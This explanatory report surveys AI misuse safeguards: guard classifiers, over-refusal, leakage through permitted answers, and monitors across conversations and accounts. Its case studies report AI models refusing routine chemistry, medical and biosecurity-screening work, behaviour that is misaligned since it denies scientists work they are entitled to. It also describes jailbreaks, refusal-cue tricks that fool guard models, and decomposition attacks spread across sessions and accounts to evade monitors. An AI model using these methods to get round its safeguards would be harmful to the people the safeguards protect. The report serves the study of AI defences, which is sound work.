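Classifier training, like refusal training, rewards any feature that separates the examples, even one unrelated to harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in guard models, ready-made classifiers that developers can place around a chatbot.

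In the public training set WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another public training set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful". Most of these labels are probably correct, because refusals are usually harmless. But the data includes almost no answers that contain both refusal language and harmful content, so a model trained on it may learn that refusal language rules out harmful content.

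To test this, Feng and colleagues took harmful answers and added only a short cue associated with refusals. The harmful content was still there, so the verdict should have stayed the same. As a control, they repeated the test with phrases that don't express refusal. The table gives the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of three added phrases turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

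| Guard model | Training data | With refusal cues | With control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The last two models did little worse with refusal cues than with control phrases. The Aegis2 data includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers in various styles, such as explanations of a danger or offers of other help, so harmlessness is less closely tied to one way of speaking. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training data is responsible, but the pattern is what we would expect if it were. Four other guard models with undisclosed training data also showed the shortcut to some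 degree, and smaller versions of a model were generally more affected than larger ones.

The weakness can be at least partly repaired. Feng and colleagues identified a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut and suppressed them in seven guard models. The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the models recognised real refusals almost as well as before.

The study shows that a classifier can do well on a standard test and still rely on wording that has nothing to do with what an answer enables. The same kind of mistake could cause over-refusal, if the vocabulary of a restricted subject is enough to raise the score the classifier gives a harmless answer. The study didn't test the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own products, and those classifiers may have different weaknesses.

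### The 2025 system and its successor

Sharma and colleagues report on more than one version of their system, and their strongest evidence on safety comes from a different version than their strongest evidence on drawbacks. For the safety test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most restricted questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product.

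The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. No human red-teaming programme targeted this version. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, which covered more types of weapon, over-refusal was about 1.74%, so a wider policy seems to make the model refuse more harmless requests even with a better classifier.

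Cunningham and colleagues published the successor in January 2026. Its classifiers read the answer together with the question, because some answers are only recognisable in context. "Two parts to one, then simmer" could describe porridge or the house sauce, and the customer's question shows which. Reading both takes more compute, so the final system first runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a full classifier. The first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the model already computes that activity to write its answer.

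A single spurious spike in the probe's score could block a harmless answer, so the team trained the probe on scores averaged over neighbouring tokens to make it respond only to a sustained signal. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
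|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing, but the improvement in over-refusal is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, a fairer baseline. The final version also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

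The safety ranking is uncertain because it is based on very few high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get substantial answers to more than five of eight restricted questions. Attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. A second would have raised its rate to about 0.010 per thousand attempts, worse than the two previous versions. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version or the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

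*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for Google's models. It uses two thresholds, and only requests that score between them go to a language model that takes more compute to run, so the gap between the thresholds determines how much compute the system uses. Google's researchers also measure false positives on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, separately from other false positives. The hard-negative rate is more useful for adjacent domains, because an average over all traffic consists mostly of requests that are easy to classify.

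### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 science requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 |
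| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on *f* than on *c*. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share only to 0.99%, whereas cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 0.05% would raise it to about 16%.

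The formula also shows why a second check is appealing. If another classifier with the same accuracy checked the 10,094 flagged requests and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 90 harmful and 100 legitimate requests would remain flagged, so nearly half the flags would be right. But real classifiers tend to share some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, which is one reason combining the probe with a classifier worked well. Shared mistakes are likely in adjacent domains, because legitimate questions there resemble restricted ones.

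Blocking can be reasonable even when most flags are wrong. In the example, the developer interrupts about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops, and may consider that acceptable if the harm would be severe and the interruption is brief. A single flag would be a poor basis for banning someone, though. If every request came from a different user, closing accounts after one flag would remove about 105 legitimate users for each misuser.

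Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. If chemistry made up 1% of a chatbot's traffic and all the wrongful blocks fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of chemistry requests were wrongly blocked.

### What wide blocking costs scientists

The chemistry results in the 2025 paper show how unevenly wrongful blocking can fall. The version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on general traffic wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier lacked the expertise to judge complex material. Their finding that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks supports this explanation.

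*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure. While studying whether a guarded model's answers could train another model, the team asked Anthropic's 2025 demonstration system questions about making ordinary organic compounds, and it refused 99.92% of them. This shows that a strict setting can block almost an entire legitimate area. The paper also quotes the 26.05% figure, but Sharma and colleagues measured that on the later, narrower version with different questions, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how one system treats easy and hard chemistry.

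Newer products still refuse routine scientific material. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that on RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, the cases Fable 5 refused most often were standard presentations of inherited metabolic disorders. The model also refused anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions of the kind medical students face every year. Anthropic's documentation describes a classifier aimed at dual-use content that could give malicious users uplift, and reports that it affects fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The evaluators couldn't inspect the system, so it is unclear whether the classifier blocks far more than its stated purpose requires or something Anthropic hasn't described is causing the refusals.

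Over-refusal can also hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 harmless stand-ins for toxins and 100 stand-ins for benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to examine 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 57 and 37, so its refusals distinguished the two groups much less clearly. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. A laboratory relying on Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 for this check would have had no result for almost half of the sequences.

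Scientists' own accounts add detail, but they are anecdotes and can't provide a refusal rate. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe one case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). In September 2026 they asked several models to research a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

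This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence about which model is better at biology. It does show a limit on what the refusal could achieve, because equally good help was available elsewhere for a few cents. Constantinides also writes that Claude's strictness has varied from day to day within the same release, and that elementary questions were blocked in a week when the model freely discussed more sensitive material. If his experience is typical, researchers can't learn where the boundary is and plan around it.

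In the most serious reported case, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article omits how many people were affected, what they had asked and whether the block delayed their work. If the report is accurate, over-refusal affected some of the people with the strongest claim to an answer, but the article gives too little detail to show that public health suffered.

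### Why developers accept the cost

Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks some legitimate work. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, as saying that it accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

Anthropic's main reason is that intent is hard to read in biology. Its September 2026 report on misuse, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, notes that the same line of questioning may serve a weapon, a vaccine or a forecast of how a disease will spread. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) cites the view of Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, that people seldom ask outright for a weapon and that the danger comes from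 specialised help given a little at a time. If Klein is right, a classifier that blocks only openly harmful requests will miss most of the serious cases, and a developer that wants to catch them has to block some of the neighbouring science too.

Sharma and colleagues offer a different argument, which is that partial blocking can have a large effect on a long task. In their simplified model, a person must complete *N* steps in a row. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the safeguards, the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one, which works half the time, in the remaining 40%. The chance of success per step is then

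0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the whole task falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to roughly 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

The researchers present this as an illustration and acknowledge that real steps depend on one another and that people can often recover from a mistake by asking again. Adjacent domains weaken the illustration further, because someone who fills the gaps in partial answers with permitted questions raises their success rate back towards 95% per step.

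Developers have both narrowed and widened their blocking since 2025. Better methods cut the share of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers refused from 44% in the prototype to 0.05% in the January 2026 system. Later, as its models became more capable, the company tightened the rules for biology again. Leong writes that Fable 5's safeguards reject dual-use biology questions "entirely", although that is his word and not a quotation from Anthropic. According to a notice Constantinides received from Opus 5.5, the model has stronger safeguards because it is more capable, and they can flag work close to biology research. Fallback models and vetted access reduce the effect of some of these blocks.

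Classifiers can also improve with use. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding harmless categories that one version tended to block, adding them to the allowed list and retraining. This helps most in subjects where enough people notice and report the false positives. Someone must also judge how much restricted knowledge each new category contains.

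## Permitted answers that add up to a refused one

Several harmless answers can together reveal a secret that none of them states, as with the cooking lessons in the first section. Researchers have found ways to measure this kind of leak, which show why a limit on each answer is a poor guide to what a set of answers reveals.

### Three questions about ingredients

Suppose a customer wants the recipe for the house sauce and has narrowed it down to eight recipes in an old cookbook. All eight seem equally likely, so a guess has a 12.5% chance of being right. The recipes differ in whether they contain flour, butter and wine, and each of the eight possible combinations appears once. The restaurant's assistant refuses to give the recipe, but it answers questions about ingredients because diners with coeliac disease or a milk allergy need to know.

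| Permitted question | Recipes left | Chance of naming the right one |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 12.5% |
| Does the sauce contain flour? | 4 | 25% |
| Does it contain butter? | 2 | 50% |
| Does it contain wine? | 1 | 100% |

After three answers, the customer can open the cookbook at the right page, although no answer names the recipe. The questions can be asked in any order, and one answer alone would only raise the customer's chance of guessing the right recipe from 12.5% to 25%.

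*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a 2024 paper by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, gives a formal account of the problem that distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary, such as someone attempting a jailbreak, tries to make a model produce a forbidden output and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to become more confident in a forbidden conclusion, using any answers that help. The customer fails all three times as a security adversary, because none of the answers is forbidden, but succeeds completely as an inferential adversary.

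### How much a set of answers leaks

The formal account compares what the adversary believes before and after the conversation. The notation here is slightly simpler than the paper's.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Number of permitted questions asked | 3 |
| *h* | Record of those questions and their answers | The three answers about ingredients |
| *A* | Set of restricted answers to the refused question | The house recipe |
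| *p*₀(*a*) | Adversary's belief in answer *a* beforehand | 12.5% for each recipe |
| *p*(*a* \| *h*) | Adversary's belief in *a* after seeing *h* | 100% for the house recipe |

The leakage from one conversation is

*L*(*h*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *h*) × log₂[*p*(*a* | *h*) / *p*₀(*a*)]

where the sum covers every answer *a* in *A*. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. Any one of the ingredient answers alone leaks 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125) = 0.25 bits. All three together leak 1 × log₂(1/0.125) = 3 bits, four times the sum of the separate leaks.

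Multiplying the logarithm by the belief separates large leaks from small ones. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score. With the weighting, the first counts as a leak of about 2.85 bits and the second as about 0.03.

The same answer can leak different amounts of information to different people. A customer who already knows the recipe learns nothing from the answer about wine, while one choosing between two recipes gains one bit, four times as much as one choosing among eight. Like uplift, the measure counts only what the model adds. A classifier given only a single answer therefore can't determine how close the reader already is to the refused one.

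### From one conversation to a guarantee

A developer needs a limit that holds before anyone asks a question. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define *expected impermissible information leakage*, an average over all the records that a conversation might produce:

*E* = Σ *P*(*h*) × *L*(*h*)

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability of record *h*, given the questions and any safeguard between the model and the user. The sum covers every possible record.

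The leakage measure resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information uses the same formula but counts every possible answer, not only those in *A*. The difference matters when someone becomes confident in a conclusion the developer doesn't mind. If the customer became certain of one of the seven wrong recipes, a mistake the owner has no reason to prevent, mutual information would count 3 bits for that conversation and the leakage measure would count none.

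Any safeguard that changes the distribution of answers a user receives is a *censorship mechanism*, written *M*. It is a (*k*, ε)-information censorship mechanism if

the largest possible *E* over *k* questions ≤ ε

where ε is the leakage the developer will tolerate. "Largest possible" covers every choice of *k* questions and every adversary in a set Φ, which contains the different starting beliefs the developer wants to guard against.

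Checking every combination of *k* questions quickly becomes impractical, so the paper asks what a limit on single answers can guarantee. If *M* keeps the expected leakage of each answer to at most ε, the composition theorem gives

*E* over *k* questions ≤ *k*ε + *D*

The extra term *D* measures how much each answer depends on the earlier ones, given the truth about the restricted question, summed over the second to the *k*th answers. In the kitchen example, *D* is zero because the recipe determines each answer. The theorem is *non-adaptive*, meaning that *M* handles each question without access to earlier ones. Glukhov and colleagues chose this condition because an adversary can ask each question in a separate conversation. The theorem doesn't cover a stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones.

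The limit therefore grows with every question. A developer who wants to keep the total within a fixed amount has to divide that amount by the number of questions an adversary might ask, and usually can't know that number.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee concerns average leakage, which can be low even when a particular conversation reveals everything. Before asking anything, the customer considers eight sets of answers equally likely, and only one of them points to the house recipe. The expected leakage is therefore 0.125 bits for each question and 3/8, or 0.375 bits, for all three, which is exactly the sum the theorem predicts. But the customer who receives the true answers learns the recipe with certainty, a leak of 3 bits. The average is lower because it includes the answers the customer would have received if the house used one of the other seven recipes.

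The proof also has a gap. Its final step sums over every possible answer instead of only those in *A*, so the bound holds when every candidate is restricted but can fail when only some are. For example, suppose there are three equally likely recipes, one of them secret, and two questions that can each rule out a different harmless recipe. Each answer has an expected leakage of 0.195 bits and *D* is zero, so the theorem would limit the pair to 0.39 bits. But together the answers can identify the secret recipe, and their expected leakage is 0.528 bits. The main idea still holds, since the example shows that combined answers can leak even more than the bound allows, but a developer shouldn't treat *k*ε as a guaranteed maximum.

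### Why a tighter limit costs usefulness

To show what a mechanism with such a limit might look like, Glukhov and colleagues borrow *randomised response* from survey research, where random noise protects the people who answer sensitive questions. Their version returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. To keep the expected leakage of each answer below ε, the developer sets

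*t* = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single unfiltered answer)

or *t* = 1 if that fraction is above 1. The safe reply must reveal nothing. An assistant that went silent only when the true answer was "yes" would give the answer away by its silence, whereas a random choice that ignores the answer doesn't.

In the kitchen, each real answer doubles the customer's chance of naming the recipe, and each empty reply leaves it unchanged. If the customer asks each question once, the average chance after three questions is (1 + *t*)³/8.

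| Ingredient questions answered (*t*) | Customer's chance of naming the recipe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 42.2% |
| 10% | 16.6% |
| 0% | 12.5% |

At *t* = 10% the secret is fairly safe, but nine out of ten diners who ask about flour get no reply. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, the assistant's usefulness on these questions falls to *t*. The owner also has to plan for people who ask more than three questions. To keep total leakage the same over 30 equally revealing questions, the assistant could answer only 1% of them.

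Randomised response is a crude mechanism, and a better one might lose less. The paper therefore also derives a limit for any mechanism that keeps the expected leakage of each answer below ε:

*U* ≤ ε + min(*R* + *E*′)

*U* is the average information an honest user gains about their own question from one reply. *R* is how uncertain someone would still be about that question if they already knew the answer to the restricted question. *E*′ is the average information the same reply gives an adversary about permitted conclusions. The minimum is over all restricted questions and all adversaries in Φ.

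*R* is large for a question about bread, because knowing the sauce recipe tells you little about bread, so the limit hardly matters. *R* is zero for a question about flour in the sauce, because anyone with the recipe has the answer. If the owner also considers every conclusion about the recipe restricted, *E*′ is zero and the diner can learn no more than ε. Honest users lose most on the questions closest to the secret. When many conclusions are harmless, *E*′ can be large. The formula allows more useful answers in that case, but it doesn't show how to build a mechanism that provides them.

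Privacy researchers have faced the same problem. Removing names from a dataset didn't make people anonymous, because a combination of ordinary attributes could still identify someone. That failure led to differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit what a release reveals about any one person. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studied groups of AI agents that each held part of someone's private data. When each agent reasoned about what the questioner might be after, leakage fell but harmless tasks suffered more. When the agents consulted one another before responding, they balanced privacy and usefulness better. This suggests sharing information between safeguards may work better than making each one stricter.

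### Evidence from models

In the published 2025 version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Safety filters flagged every question as unsafe when it was asked directly. A smaller model had up to six exchanges with a larger, guarded one, and the researchers compared the smaller model's confidence in the correct answer before and after. Asking related questions leaked more on average than a standard jailbreak method and triggered the filters less often.

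The test shows that permitted answers can change a model's conclusions, but its questions are only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The experts who worked on the original question set didn't consider the questions explicitly dangerous, and choosing the right option from a list is much easier than completing a harmful task.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that doesn't. Together, the models could complete harmful tasks much more often than either could alone, even though the capable model gave only harmless answers.

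Permitted answers can also leak information from a model's prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in the prompt, its answers to ordinary requests carry some information about it.

### A task that needs four answers

The kitchen example concerns a single fact, but many restricted tasks require several pieces of help. Suppose a task requires four answers, and each request is indistinguishable from an ordinary user's request for the same information. A safeguard that blocks a share *b* of the misuser's requests must then block the same share of those ordinary requests. If each request is blocked independently and nobody retries, the misuser's chance of getting all four answers is (1 − *b*)⁴.

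| Matched benign requests blocked (*b*) | Chance that the misuser gets all four answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 41.0% |
| 44% | 9.8% |

Blocking 1% of requests barely affects the misuser. To keep the misuser's chance of completing the task under 10%, the safeguard has to block 1 − 0.1^(1/4) of them, or about 44%. A better classifier of single requests wouldn't help, because in this example the requests contain nothing for it to detect.

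Four parts per task is a realistic number for at least one set of tasks. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 91 synthetic programming tasks that need about four parts each, 365 in total. They also collected 11,393 matched benign requests, counting a request as matched only if the model's answer passed the same tests as the part it was meant to match.

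The results show that independent blocking, at 44%, refuses more matched benign requests than necessary, because stopping two parts of a task achieves no more than stopping one. A defender who knew exactly which parts made up each task could block one necessary part of each and allow the rest. With one matched benign request per part, this would stop all 91 tasks while refusing 91 of 365 matched requests, or 24.93%. With the full collection, blocking the part of each task that had the fewest matched requests reduced the share refused to 17.54%. That lower figure depends on how many matched requests the team built for each part, so it may not reflect ordinary demand.

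This ideal defender has information that a real one lacks. Its refusals fall entirely on people who need the blocked parts, so someone with an honest reason to ask for one would never get an answer. Its advantage over independent blocking also nearly disappears when it can block only a small share of requests. With four parts and a limit of 1% on blocked matched requests, it lets 96.0% of tasks through, compared with 96.1% for independent blocking.

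The number of parts makes a larger difference. If each part is blocked independently, keeping the chance of completing the task under 10% requires a block rate of about 21% for a task with ten parts and 4.5% for one with fifty. This supports the earlier argument that partial blocking can protect long tasks, provided that the misuser needs every part and can't get any of them elsewhere.

### When the pieces don't fit together

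Both examples assume that the parts are available. The customer starts with a list of eight recipes that includes the right one, and narrowing thousands of possible sauces to those eight may be most of the work. Some secrets have no useful parts, so if the owner's secret is the exact weight of salt, lessons on flour and butter won't reveal it.

Models run into the same difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues found that many attempts failed because a smaller question lacked the context needed to answer it. Other questions were about a single fact that nobody could deduce from simpler ones. Sun and colleagues began their main selection with 491 tasks that commercial models refused as direct requests. Only 262 remained after the team checked that a model could produce every part and that the parts worked together. The 91 tasks in the main test come from those 262, so its results apply to tasks already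 known to split well.

Someone also has to assemble the answers correctly. If the customer draws the wrong conclusion from one answer in ten, three questions lead to the right recipe 72.9% of the time. Twenty yes-or-no questions could in principle pick one recipe out of about a million, but at the same error rate the customer would succeed only 12.2% of the time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, success varied widely depending on which weaker model finished the task, and more capable models generally did better. Those weaker models date from 2023, so poor assembly is probably a smaller obstacle now.

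Some tasks are hard even for someone who has all the facts. A customer with the complete recipe may still burn the butter or split the sauce. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice's main obstacle in biology is practical laboratory skill. If so, a person could collect every relevant fact and still fail at the experiment, and judging the danger by the facts leaked would overstate it. But this protection is incomplete, because the customer can also ask the assistant why a sauce has split, as any home cook might.

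## Monitoring across requests and accounts

A safeguard that judges one request at a time would allow all three ingredient questions from the previous section, because each is harmless. A stateful monitor also checks earlier requests, so it can detect that the same customer has asked about flour, butter and wine. This works only if the monitor can connect the three questions, which is difficult when they come from different conversations or accounts.

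### What a monitor stores and when it acts

The designer first has to decide what to store. Rereading a user's whole history at every request would be slow and expensive, so most systems keep only part of it. They may save the most suspicious prompts, a checklist of what the user has already obtained, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

The monitor then has to group the stored requests, either by conversation, by account or by similarity of content. To estimate what a group adds up to, it can total the suspicion scores, have a language model read the requests together, or compare the checklist with the parts of a known task. If *T* is the set of parts a restricted task needs and *V* is the set a user has obtained, the user's progress is

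|*V* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

and the monitor acts when the next answer would bring this fraction up to a threshold.

In the kitchen example, *T* contains the answers about flour, butter and wine. With a threshold of 100%, the monitor blocks the third answer, which leaves the customer choosing between two recipes. With a threshold of two-thirds, it blocks the second answer and leaves four recipes, but it also blocks every diner who has both coeliac disease and a milk allergy.

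The developer can act on what monitoring finds by blocking the answer, restricting the account, or escalating the case to a slower model or a human reviewer. Escalation saves computing, as it does with two-stage classifiers, but the developer can't take back an answer the assistant gave before the check.

### Within one conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 configurations of monitors that read a single conversation, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The main decomposition set has 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones.

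They also checked whether each monitor's first flag was well timed, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The table shows four configurations that used the same underlying model.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the requests so far | 96% | 17% |
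| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation so far | 93% | 50% |

Access to history clearly helps a monitor detect harm, but most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the misuser, but it may mean the monitor is reacting to a sensitive subject instead of a harmful act. Such a monitor would also interrupt honest users in adjacent domains.

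A further test supports this concern. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, although the agent had done nothing harmful.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test data, and fixing them in advance lowered the well-timed share by about 12 percentage points on average for one model. The allowed false-alarm rate is also far higher than the rate at which Anthropic's recent classifiers refuse real traffic. A single model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool result, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

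### Across one account's sessions

A monitor that reads only one conversation has no record of it when the user starts another. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the effect by giving nine models two harmful tasks that an expert had split into parts. An attempt succeeded if the combined answers met at least half of the task's criteria. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were spread over a conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Separate sessions made little difference for two of the models.

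An account-level monitor can restore the lost history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested one on sub-questions derived from difficult questions that guarded models refuse. They reported AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. An off-the-shelf guard model that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the sub-questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, so the sub-questions remained harder to detect.

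The researchers then gave the monitor a user's history of 10 to 400 prompts. A simple version keeps only the latest prompts, so a long run of ordinary questions pushes older suspicious ones out. Their version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts, however old, and a language model reads these together to judge the user. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small guard model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger general model. Combining prompts evidently requires some reasoning ability. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of the history.

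Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, uses a checklist. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks each capability as supplied (1) or not (0). If *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ are the checklists from *n* sessions, the user's inventory is

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

so a capability stays on the list once any session has supplied it. Harmless sessions and repeated answers add nothing. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of any attack's requirements.

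On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages across sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining sessions, and the three-point advantage of Magnet's checklist is small for a test of this size. Magnet's advantage was clearer when the histories were full of repeats. At the highest level of repetition, it caught 66% of attacks, while the 20-message detector caught 43%.

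Isak and Dressman report precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of a false-alarm rate. Magnet's other scores imply a precision of about 95%. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet would have flagged roughly 3.6% of harmless users. At that rate, on a service where one account in 10,000 was collecting parts of an attack, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Magnet also detects only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts, and its evaluation assumes that each attacker stays on one account.

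### Across many accounts

To connect requests from different accounts, a monitor can group them by content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for AI agents that handles each new transcript in five steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the transcript a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the transcript into an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster of similar transcripts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
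3. It stores the transcript and score in the cluster and discards duplicates.
4. It escalates if the new transcript looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold. The second rule also requires several earlier transcripts with fairly high scores.
5. A language model reads the new transcript alongside the most suspicious related ones, and allows or refuses the request.

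Comparing a transcript with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier transcript, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

The researchers split each cybersecurity attack across several accounts and hid it in ordinary traffic from coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and blocked 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0% and blocked 2.72%. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, and each blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations.

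Memory across accounts therefore helps, but the monitor still blocks more harmless conversations than harmful ones, even at a ratio of a hundred harmless to one harmful. Misuse is probably much rarer than this on a real service.

Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that related requests sometimes fell into neighbouring clusters, so the team redesigned the monitor to gather evidence from several clusters at once. It also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. The researchers don't claim to have solved the problem, since the method depends on the pieces of an attack leaving similar traces.

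*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work without account information. It uses an encoder trained to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if their wording and subject differ. The system blocks a request that lands close to any earlier one, unless the two are nearly identical, in which case it repeats the earlier decision. On the team's own data, TwinGate blocked at least one request in over 76% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average between the second and third requests, after the model had already given some answers.

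These studies differ both in what the monitor can read and in the harmless traffic it has to leave alone.

| Study | What the monitor reads | Which requests it can connect | Harmless traffic in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Requests, answers and tool results | One conversation | Harmless agent tasks split into steps |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts | One account | Sub-questions of exam-style questions that models answer |
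| Isak and Dressman | The assistant's answers | One account's sessions | Ordinary chats and failed attacks |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Agent transcripts | All accounts | Ordinary coding and web tasks |
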